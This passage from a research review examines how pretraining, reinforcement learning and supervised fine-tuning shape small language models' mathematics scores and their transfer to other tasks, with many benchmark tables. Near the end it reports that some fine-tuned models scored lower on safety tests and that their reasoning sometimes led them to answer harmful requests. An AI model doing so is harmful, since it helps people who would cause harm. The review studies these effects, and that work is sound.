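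The slope was harder to predict, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining therefore led to both higher scores and faster improvement. A similar effect might explain why the *OctoThinker* checkpoints with the same score before reinforcement learning had different scores after it.

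Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the two terms on the other 35 and predicting the missing score. The typical error was 1.0 points when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and number of tokens. The error was 4.8 points when they used the smaller models to predict the scores of the largest ones, which had 680 million parameters. Predictions for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters could be even less accurate.

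Pretraining's effect on the limit of improvement may be even more important. The researchers estimated the score that each of ten 20-million-parameter models would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. Anyone testing the reinforcement learning recipe on only one of these models could have reached a very different conclusion about how good it was, depending on the model.

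More reinforcement learning raised pass@16 much less. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and often gained more from extra pretraining. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The first effect may be elicitation rather than new ability, because a move with a probability of 4% already appears at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time.

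Shen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in mathematics. They pretrained a 1.48-billion-parameter model with the OLMo-2 design, which they call a 1B model, on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and put each through a short final stage of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions, and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO.

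Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers call this early evidence. All the checkpoints came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens. Any two quantities that improve steadily during training will also have a high rank correlation. The chess results are stronger evidence because they cover several model sizes and include predictions for runs left out of the fit.

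Neither experiment shows that pretraining loss could predict whether Llama or Qwen would gain more. Within each experiment, the models were trained on the same kind of data, and Gandhi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a modest change in the content of training data can matter a great deal.

### Fine-tuning without pretraining

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) obtained high mathematics scores without pretraining, even though the results above suggest it is indispensable. They trained models with the Qwen2.5 design from three starting points: random weights, a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and Alibaba's full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which processed about 100 billion tokens from a dataset of about 3.2 million mathematics questions and answers.

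The table gives pass@1, in percent, for models with no pretraining, short pretraining and full pretraining, in that order.

| Size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.0 / 26.7 / 56.0 | 30.7 / 21.7 / 38.0 | 19.3 / 16.0 / 35.3 |
| 3B | 40.7 / 44.0 / 62.7 | 26.7 / 35.7 / 47.0 | 21.7 / 23.7 / 41.0 |
| 7B | 42.7 / 50.7 / 67.0 | 27.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 | 23.3 / 33.0 / 44.3 |
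| 14B | 41.7 / 57.7 / 60.3 | 30.3 / 44.7 / 47.0 | 25.3 / 34.0 / 40.3 |

A 7B model that started from random weights solved 42.7% of AIME 2024 problems. The 1.5B version scored 32.0%, slightly above the 28.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which started from a base model specialised in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the test settings differed.

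These scores show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to solve new competition problems. A model with random weights has no existing ability to elicit, so the scores must come from what it learned in fine-tuning. Recall of test questions can't explain all of the scores, because the fine-tuning dataset came out in April 2025, before HMMT November 2025, and its developers had removed questions that closely resembled existing benchmarks.

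The small model did so with an enormous amount of training material, though. The solutions came from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, both large models with extensive pretraining. So although the small model skipped pretraining, it still learned from the products of its teachers' pretraining. The result is also weak evidence about fine-tuning on small datasets, such as Yang and colleagues' ten worked examples.

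Full pretraining still added 7 to 20 points on AIME 2025 and 15 to 21 on HMMT November 2025. It also made learning faster. Models without it were much weaker during the first few thousand of the 50,000 steps, so its advantage would probably have been larger with less fine-tuning. The comparison may also understate the benefit of pretraining because every model had the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴. A high rate suits random weights but could overwrite some of what a pretrained model has learned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a rate 15 times lower when they continued training Llama 3B.

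The short pretraining, on 10 billion tokens, gave the 14B model most of the benefit of full pretraining with less than a thousandth of Alibaba's total. In the 1.5B model, however, scores fell on all three contests and on MATH-500. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from better starting weights and a basic grasp of language, since the short pretraining did not specifically include mathematics.

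They interpret their results as evidence that modern fine-tuning fits models to the kinds of questions in popular benchmarks. The resulting skill does seem narrow. The models fine-tuned on mathematics solved less than 1% of programming problems, even with full pretraining, whereas the untuned Qwen2.5-7B solved at least 10%. Part of this gap may arise because the fine-tuned models no longer present programs in the required form. But a model that solves new contest problems has learned more than the answers to a benchmark, though perhaps little else.

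Hassid and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and accept that pretraining remains critical. Reinforcement learning could not have started from random weights, because a model with random weights would produce no correct answers to reward. Most of the underlying skill in a model trained mainly with reinforcement learning must come from earlier stages, including any supervised fine-tuning, whereas a model distilled from millions of solutions can get much of its skill from the fine-tuning itself.

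### Evidence from a single model family

A gain on one model family shows that a method works on that family, but not how large the gain would be on another. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 60% on Countdown and Llama scored 30%, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the method. A poor result also doesn't prove that the method can't work on a model family, since it worked well on Llama after priming with only 1,000 examples.

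Testing a method on several sizes of Qwen2.5 adds less evidence than it seems to, because models in a family usually share much of their pretraining data. If that data suits the method, every size may benefit. A second family with different data is a better check, although both families' data can still favor the method or contain the same leaked benchmark.

Comparing two methods on the same base model is fairer than comparing scores from different models, but which method does better may still depend on the base model. It did when Cai and colleagues compared their curriculum with ordinary RLVR.

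A developer could find out how much a method depends on pretraining by applying it to several checkpoints of one openly documented model, as Shen and colleagues did with their 1B model. If the gain appears only in later checkpoints, the method needs something the model learned after the earlier ones, and the developer can search the training data for it.

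## Training on easier problems and testing on harder ones

Another way to check a gain is to test the model on harder problems than it trained on. If a model trains on school word problems and then does better on competition mathematics, the improvement can't come from practice on competition questions. Several studies have found such transfer in small models. But the gains usually shrink as the test gets harder, and one of the largest came from training that gave the model no information about which answers were right.

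### What a harder test adds

A model that has only learned the style of GSM8K can still do well on GSM1k, whose new questions match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Harder questions are more likely to expose such a narrow fit, because they usually need longer solutions and methods that the fine-tuning data don't contain. Fine-tuning on GSM8K also can't leak the answers to an AIME, although the model may have already seen them in pretraining.

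A model can still improve on harder questions without learning any new kind of step, just by getting each step right more often. This helps more on longer problems. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% lifts the score on a 4-step problem from 66% to 81%, and on a 12-step problem from 28% to 54%.

Hard benchmarks contain some easy questions, so a higher average doesn't mean the model can now solve the hard ones. When a model scores near zero at first because it runs out of tokens or formats its answers badly, fixing either problem can multiply its score.

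### GSM8K or MATH as training data

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) compared easy and hard training data for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used GRPO with LoRA to train the models on GSM8K, on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, or on all five levels of MATH. They then tested the models on 1,892 MATH problems with numerical answers, covering algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability.

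At 1.5B and 3B parameters, the models trained on GSM8K did best, even though the test came from MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated by pooling the paper's results for the four subjects.

| MATH level | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH 1–3 | 1.5B, MATH 1–5 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH 1–3 | 3B, MATH 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 83.2 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 55.1 | 70.6 | 65.7 | 70.9 |
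| 3 | 53.8 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 63.4 | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 30.9 | 28.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 21.2 |
| All | 44.6 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 54.1 | 50.4 | 51.2 |

The advantage of training on GSM8K was small on the hardest problems. At level 5, the 1.5B model trained on GSM8K solved 8 more of the 444 problems than either model trained on MATH, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage was almost entirely in algebra. The 1.5B GSM8K model solved 106 more problems than the 1.5B model trained on all of MATH, and 100 of those were in algebra. At 3B, the GSM8K model solved 59 more algebra problems and 4 fewer in the other three subjects combined. Word problems give practice in turning a description into quantities and equations, which is more useful in algebra than in counting and probability.

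Yadav and colleagues report the opposite result for the 0.5B model, which scored 16.3% after training on GSM8K and 22.1% after training on the easier MATH problems. They conclude that very small models need training on the target dataset. But calculating the GSM8K model's overall score from their breakdown by subject and level gives about 24.6%, and the same calculation reproduces all eight other overall scores. If the breakdown is right, GSM8K training did best at every model size.

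Their explanation is that small models rarely solve hard problems during training, so these problems add noise instead of useful feedback. In line with this, the 1.5B model scored higher on the full test set, which includes non-numerical answers, after training on levels 1 to 3 (38.4%) than after training on all levels (36.6%). Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set, gave a worse result than training on all the problems, so the smaller number of problems doesn't explain the gain.

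The reward rule may have contributed to this noise. When all four sampled answers to a hard problem are wrong but readable, their rewards differ only slightly, based on tags and length. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. On hard problems, the model would then mostly learn how to present an answer.

The comparison between GSM8K and MATH is less reliable because the two training recipes also differed. The GSM8K runs used more than three times the learning rate, two passes through the data instead of one, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a different prompt and reward. Any of these could have produced a gap of 3 to 5 points.

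Yadav and colleagues also infer a "capacity boundary", a difficulty beyond which models of this size can't learn to reason, but their results don't establish one. The marking program could find no answer in 18.1% of the 1.5B model's responses to level 5 problems, and the training allowed at most 768 tokens. Hassid and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone to get a model of the same 1.5B design to solve about a third of AIME 2024. The limit that Yadav and colleagues found therefore comes from their training method rather than the model's size.

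Gains from supervised fine-tuning can also shrink as the test problems get harder. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2B on 10,000 word problems from the OrcaMath dataset. The model's score rose by 5.7 points on OrcaMath, 4.6 on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

### Three models trained on GSM8K

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, tested whether training on GSM8K transfers to problems with a wider range of difficulty. They trained three models with GRPO, using groups of 4 or 16 answers and two random seeds for each. Across six mathematics benchmarks, scores improved in 58 of 72 comparisons, with one-attempt and five-attempt scores counted separately. Seven of the others were ties and seven were losses. When the paper's results for HMMT and a set of 400 olympiad problems are included, scores improved in 73 of 96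 comparisons.

Some of these benchmarks differ little from GSM8K. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and some of MetaMathQA's questions are rewritten GSM8K training problems. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, in percent, before and after training with groups of 16.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-Mini-4B | DeepSeek-7B-Chat | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 9.1 → 20.3 | 25.6 → 30.8 | 33.5 → 36.5 |
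| MATH-500 | 11.6 → 13.3 | 15.0 → 16.1 | 70.8 → 75.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 6.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 6.0 → 6.3 |

The 4B and 7B models improved on altered school problems but hardly at all on competition problems. They could have made some progress and still scored zero, since a rise in the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 wouldn't show on 30 questions. In practice, though, both models still couldn't solve AIME problems.

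Only the distilled 1.5B model gained substantially on AIME 2026. DeepSeek released it a year before that contest, so it can't have recalled the questions. But its starting score of 1.3% is suspiciously low, since other researchers measured 20% or more for the same model on the previous two years' contests. In this study, it also scored higher on HMMT, which is normally the harder contest, than on AIME. The test conditions probably prevented it from finishing or presenting many of its AIME answers.

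If so, the training may have helped by shortening the model's answers. The model writes at length, and its answers often hit the 512-token limit during training, so it could earn the reward for correctness only by finishing sooner. In one published example, a farmer must feed 20 chickens three cups each per day and has already given them 40 cups. The untrained model calculated that 20 cups remained, then wrote several paragraphs questioning its reading of the problem and answered 25. After training, it did the calculation once and stopped at 20.

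In the other two mathematics examples, training corrected an addition error and a badly formatted final answer. The reward also depended heavily on formatting, with up to 1.7 points for form and 2.0 for a correct answer. Better arithmetic, readable answers and less wavering all help on harder problems, but none of them involves learning new competition mathematics.

### Where supervised fine-tuning stops on AIME

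A benchmark's average score doesn't show which questions a model has learned to solve, so Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the 30 questions of AIME 2024 into four tiers of difficulty in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is at least four times the size of a small model, on solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The training problems were not all easier than the AIME, so the experiment mainly shows how far up the tiers the gain extends.

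The table shows the average percent accuracy over eight attempts, with the number of questions in each tier in brackets. The 1,000-solution row averages four training runs. The last two rows show models that another team, OpenThoughts, made from the same starting model.

| Training solutions | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
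| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 114,000 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |

Training on a thousand solutions was enough for the medium questions, and the subject of the solutions hardly mattered. Models trained on a single subject, such as algebra or number theory, all solved 87% to 93% of these questions. But the solutions had to be long and in R1's style, with repeated checking. Short solutions, or ones from Google's Gemini, gave lower scores. This looks like elicitation, because a thousand algebra solutions are unlikely to teach a model the geometry and combinatorics in an AIME.

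Accuracy on hard questions rose gradually with more data. To find out why these questions were harder, Sun and colleagues split one, a geometry question about a triangle inside a circle, into four parts. The model S1.1, trained on 1,000 solutions, answered the separate parts correctly 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 32.8%, close to its 37.5% on the whole question. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from errors on individual steps, at least on this question.

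Sun and colleagues say accuracy on the hard tier levels off at about 65%, but their data don't clearly show a ceiling there. Accuracy stayed around 50% for models trained on 5,000 to 114,000 solutions, then rose by 17 points in the model trained on a million. That model's training data was also selected differently, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the selection for its 7B version favoured the benchmarks its developers reported.

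Fine-tuning did not help on the four hardest questions, however much data was used. In one of them, each corner of a regular octagon is randomly coloured red or blue, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. This is possible only if at most four corners are blue, so a solver can count the arrangements that work for each number of blue corners separately. R1 instead kept trying to combine all the rotations in one formula. It could count the working arrangements with exactly four blue corners when asked only for those, but on the full question it often gave a wrong answer after a very long attempt. Models trained to imitate R1 tend to learn the same methods.

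The way Sun and colleagues defined the tiers makes the pattern look sharper than it is. They called questions medium if models with a little fine-tuning usually solved them, and extremely hard if nearly every model failed them. Similar models will then do well on the first group and badly on the second almost by definition. The researchers found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, but they sorted those questions the same way.

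### Doubling AIME scores with school problems

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to interpret. After training on GSM8K questions without the answers, Qwen3-8B-Base improved its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined from 7.1% to 14.2%. The test had 60 questions with four attempts at each, so correct answers rose from 17 to 34 out of 240.

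Their method sharpens the model's own output distribution. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes a complete solution y, the sharpened probability is

p(y)^α / Z,

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can write only eight solutions to a problem, a correct one with probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones with probability 0.1 each. It will usually be wrong. With α = 4, the value in the experiments, the correct solution's probability rises to

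0.3⁴ / (0.3⁴ + 7 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.92.

If the most likely solution were wrong, sharpening would make the model wrong more often.

A model can't calculate Z, because it would have to sum over every possible text, so the training approximates the sharpened distribution. The model writes 16 solutions to a question in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each block. A solution gains weight when the frozen copy is confident in its blocks. The procedure drops solutions with low weight and duplicates some of the rest. The model then trains on its own solutions in proportion to their weights.

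The training never provides a reference answer or a solution from a stronger model, so it can't have taught the model facts or methods that the original lacked. Yet the gain still transfers from grade-school problems to the AIME, which means that transfer from easier to harder problems alone is not evidence of a new skill.

The share of AIME questions solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 16.7% to 26.7%. GRPO with the same number of training steps and sampled answers left that share unchanged and raised single-attempt accuracy only to 8.8%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take the rise to 26.7% as a sign that the sharpened model solves new problems. But four attempts are too few to show this, because the original model could easily fail four times on a question that it sometimes solves.

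Lowering the sampling temperature produced some of the same improvement without training. For Qwen3-14B-Base, which is above the small-model range, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised AIME accuracy from 8.8% to 12.9%, while sharpening raised it to 16.3% at temperature 1. For the 8B model, the lower temperature added 13.0 points on MATH-500 and training added 12.8. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues don't report the untrained 8B model's AIME score at the lower temperature, so it is unclear how much of the doubling in its AIME score required training.

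The difficulty of the training questions also seems to have mattered little. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.5% on MATH-500 after sharpening on GSM8K questions and 51.1% after sharpening on questions from OpenR1-Math, the collection that Sun and colleagues used, a difference within the margin of error. One would expect this if the questions only prompt the model to write solutions and the training strengthens a general tendency to write likely ones.

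This evidence favours elicitation, though the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The test had only sixty questions, and some may have been in Qwen3's pretraining data. If so, sharpening could also have made remembered answers more likely. But AIME accuracy rose in all three models tested, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which went from 4.2% to 10.8%.

### Shared methods matter more than shared topics

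A test can differ from the training data in ways other than difficulty. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model gains more from problems on the same topic or problems with the same solution method.

The researchers used two topics, probability and combinatorics, and two methods, double counting and invariant reasoning. Double counting means counting the same thing in two ways. For example, if ten people each shake hands with three others, counting by person gives 30 hands, and each handshake involves two hands, so there are 15 handshakes. Invariant reasoning uses a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Each of the four combinations of topic and method had 500 problems, which a language model wrote. They kept a problem only if three other models agreed on which method its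 solutions used.

The experiment used four sets of problems, and each set served as the test in turn. For the test on combinatorics problems with invariant solutions, for example, it compared a model trained on probability problems with invariant solutions, which share the method, with one trained on combinatorics problems with double counting, which share the topic. Training five base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each set, with three random seeds, took 60 runs, each on 450 worked solutions.

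This rotation prevents one unusually good training set from determining the result. Suppose training on the probability problems with invariant solutions adds 10 points to any test score. On a test set that shares their method, this raises the measured advantage of shared methods by 10 points. On a test set that shares their topic, it lowers that advantage by 10 points, so the two effects cancel in the average.

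Training on the shared method beat training on the shared topic in all 20 combinations of model and test set, by an average of 10.8 points. The advantage ranged from 8.2 points for Gemma-3-4B to 16.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen's score fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the shared topic and rose by 9.9 after training on the shared method. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with number theory, geometry and two other methods, and found an average advantage of 14.3 points.

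Similar wording can't explain the result, because the questions that shared a topic were worded more alike, but similar solutions might explain it. In the second experiment, the advantage averaged 24.7 points on problems that use the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) but only 3.7 points on the others. One language model wrote all the problems, and many of its pigeonhole problems may require nearly the same calculation. Goudarzi and colleagues compared the wording of the questions, not the structure of the solutions, so the models could have learned a narrow template that works in both topics.

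Learning to format answers contributes to the total gains but probably not much to the advantage of training on the shared topic. In the first experiment, four of the five models started below 5% on every test set, so learning the format could help them a lot. But both kinds of training teach it, and training on the shared topic added only about 2 to 7 points in these models.

The results also fit the transfer from GSM8K to MATH, where the gain was almost entirely in algebra, the subject closest in method to word problems. They can be reconciled with Sun and colleagues' finding that the subject of the training solutions hardly mattered, because those solutions all showed the same general habit of long, self-checking reasoning, which can help with any topic. A particular technique such as double counting helps only where it applies. A harder test may therefore overstate how broad a gain is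 if its problems use the same methods as the training data with more steps.

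## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

A model whose gains carry over to harder mathematics may still not improve in other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Most models that had succeeded in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas, and some got much worse at following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

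If a model trained on mathematics fails to improve on other subjects, that is evidence against a claim that it reasons better in general, but not against a claim that it is better at mathematics, since practice on equations teaches no chemistry and little about reading. OpenThinker3-7B scored 56.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.7% for the model it started from, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 80.0% to 41.4%. The drop on IFEval is a disadvantage for users, but it is no reason to doubt the gain on AIME.

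A gain in another subject may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning, as a gain in mathematics can.

### A survey of published models

Huan and colleagues used four benchmarks in each group. The other reasoning tasks were programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA). The last group contained IFEval, CoQA (questions about a passage), HaluEval (spotting false statements) and MC-TACO (common sense about time). For each benchmark they calculated the relative gain,

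(score after training − score before) / score before,

and averaged it within each group. Their Transferability Index is

100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics.

All four 7B models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the tasks that need little reasoning, from −3.1 for DeepSeek's distilled model to −166.3 for s1.1-7B. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 11.4 on these tasks. On the other reasoning tasks, however, three of the four supervised models had a higher index (25 to 33) than the reinforcement learning model (10).

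The index is hard to interpret because it divides by the gain in mathematics. On the tasks that need little reasoning, OpenThinker2-7B lost an average of 63% of its starting score and s1.1-7B lost 55%. OpenThinker2-7B still has the better index (−34.6) because it gained much more in mathematics. Relative gains also exaggerate small changes from a low starting score. For example, the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.9% to 1.2% on CoQA, which counted as a gain of a third.

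The survey also can't isolate the effect of training on mathematics, because the models had different training data. OpenThinker3-7B, for example, was also trained on code and science.

### Two methods on the same problems

To compare the methods directly, Huan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, which is well above the small-model range, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and the other by reinforcement learning (GRPO) using only the answers. Average mathematics scores rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning.

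Both versions also improved on average in the other reasoning tasks, but much of the gain came from ACPBench, where the base model had scored 10.7%. On the remaining three benchmarks, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning added 0.9. The difference was clearest in programming, where the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

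The methods differed most on the last group. The table also includes Alibaba's own assistant model, Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode on and off.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL | Qwen3-14B, thinking | Qwen3-14B, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 5.5 | 70.7 |

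The losses under supervised fine-tuning, which Huan and colleagues describe as forgetting, may have another cause. Alibaba's model gets nearly the same low scores on three of the four tests when it thinks at length. It scores far higher on them when it doesn't, although its weights are identical in both modes. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so a model that had forgotten everything could still get about half the answers right by guessing. A score of 2.3% must mean that the model usually gave no answer the scoring program could read.

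In one published example, the supervised model was asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. It discussed the instructions for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. Long reasoning isn't the only cause of the lower scores, because a version trained on short solutions without the reasoning also fell, to 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval.

### Gains and losses in four groups of tasks

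*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a second model family and more benchmarks. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's assistant model, on nearly the same mathematics data. Both are larger than the 2B to 8B models this report covers. The table gives percentage scores for 13 of the 18 benchmarks.

| Group | Benchmark | Qwen, start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
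|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| | AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| | CodeContests | 21.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| Knowledge and planning | GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| | ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
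| | ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| | Science | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| General capabilities | CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| | IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| | HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| | MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| | WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

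Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, but much less. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks and Gemma on only four. Both models gained most on CoQA, 41.8 points for Qwen and 26.3 for Gemma. Qwen's largest losses were about 8 points each, on WildJailbreak, another safety test, and on ToolUse, which requires the model to call software tools in an exact format. Gemma improved on ToolUse but lost 8.4 points on MC-TACO. An earlier paper, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), similarly reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms performance in other subjects less than supervised fine-tuning does, but brings only limited gains.

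Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score on all 14 benchmarks, by as much as 61.2 points on HaluEval. Qwen's score fell on ten, including a drop of 49.5 points on WildGuardTest, but rose by 13.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 16.7 on MC-TACO. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because the teacher, Qwen3-32B, came from the same model family.

The test conditions probably inflated some of these losses. Cheng and colleagues ran the supervised models in thinking mode but limited answers to 4,096 tokens on ToolUse, Science and the safety tests, so a long chain of reasoning could reach the limit before the model answered. The MC-TACO and HEAD-QA benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given answers. On these, supervised fine-tuning did not lower Qwen's scores, while Gemma lost 9.1 and 4.9 points. Gemma therefore seems to have lost some ability,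 but much less than its scores of zero suggest. However, Huan and colleagues found a large drop for Qwen on MC-TACO, so the evidence on that test is mixed.

The two studies also differ on how much reinforcement learning helped. Huan and colleagues' model reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 after 140 steps, while Cheng and colleagues' reached 33.1% after 200. On ACPBench, the same base model scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study but 54.3% in Cheng and colleagues', which reduces the gain from reinforcement learning from 54.7 points to 11.8. Most of the original gain was probably due to how the base model presented its answers.

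### Models of 4 to 8 billion parameters

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using Huan and colleagues' problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6% to 30.1%, and the 4B model's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 78.5% to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning raised both models' SciQ scores, to 90.7% and 89.5%. It also raised the 4B model's CommonsenseQA score from 20.1% to 50.5%. Guessing among five options would give about the same starting score, so the model may have had knowledge that this score did not reflect.

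These supervised models had seen each solution only once, and Huan and colleagues' models about one and a half times. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that this may be too little training for transfer. After one pass through 20,480 long solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved in mathematics but showed little transfer, as in the earlier work. With more passes, scores in other subjects typically fell, recovered and then rose above the base model's. Answers became very long while scores were down and shortened as scores recovered.

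Part of the benefit came from repetition. Training for eight passes over about 2,560 solutions gave a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over the full set. Both runs took 640 steps of the same size.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base after eight passes through three kinds of data. Countdown is the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. NuminaMath, a public collection of worked solutions, is the lower-quality comparison.

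| Benchmark | Base | Long mathematics solutions | Long Countdown solutions | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 47.7 | 26.0 | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.7 | 48.5 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 55.2 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| IFEval | 54.8 | 56.6 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics therefore need not damage a small model's other skills. Scores rose by 14 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2 on programming and instruction following. Training on the Countdown game, which contains no competition mathematics, more than doubled the AIME score, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over. Ren and colleagues report that weaker models gained little from the same long solutions and tended to copy their length. They also found that the trained models were less safe, because their reasoning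 sometimes led them to answer harmful requests.

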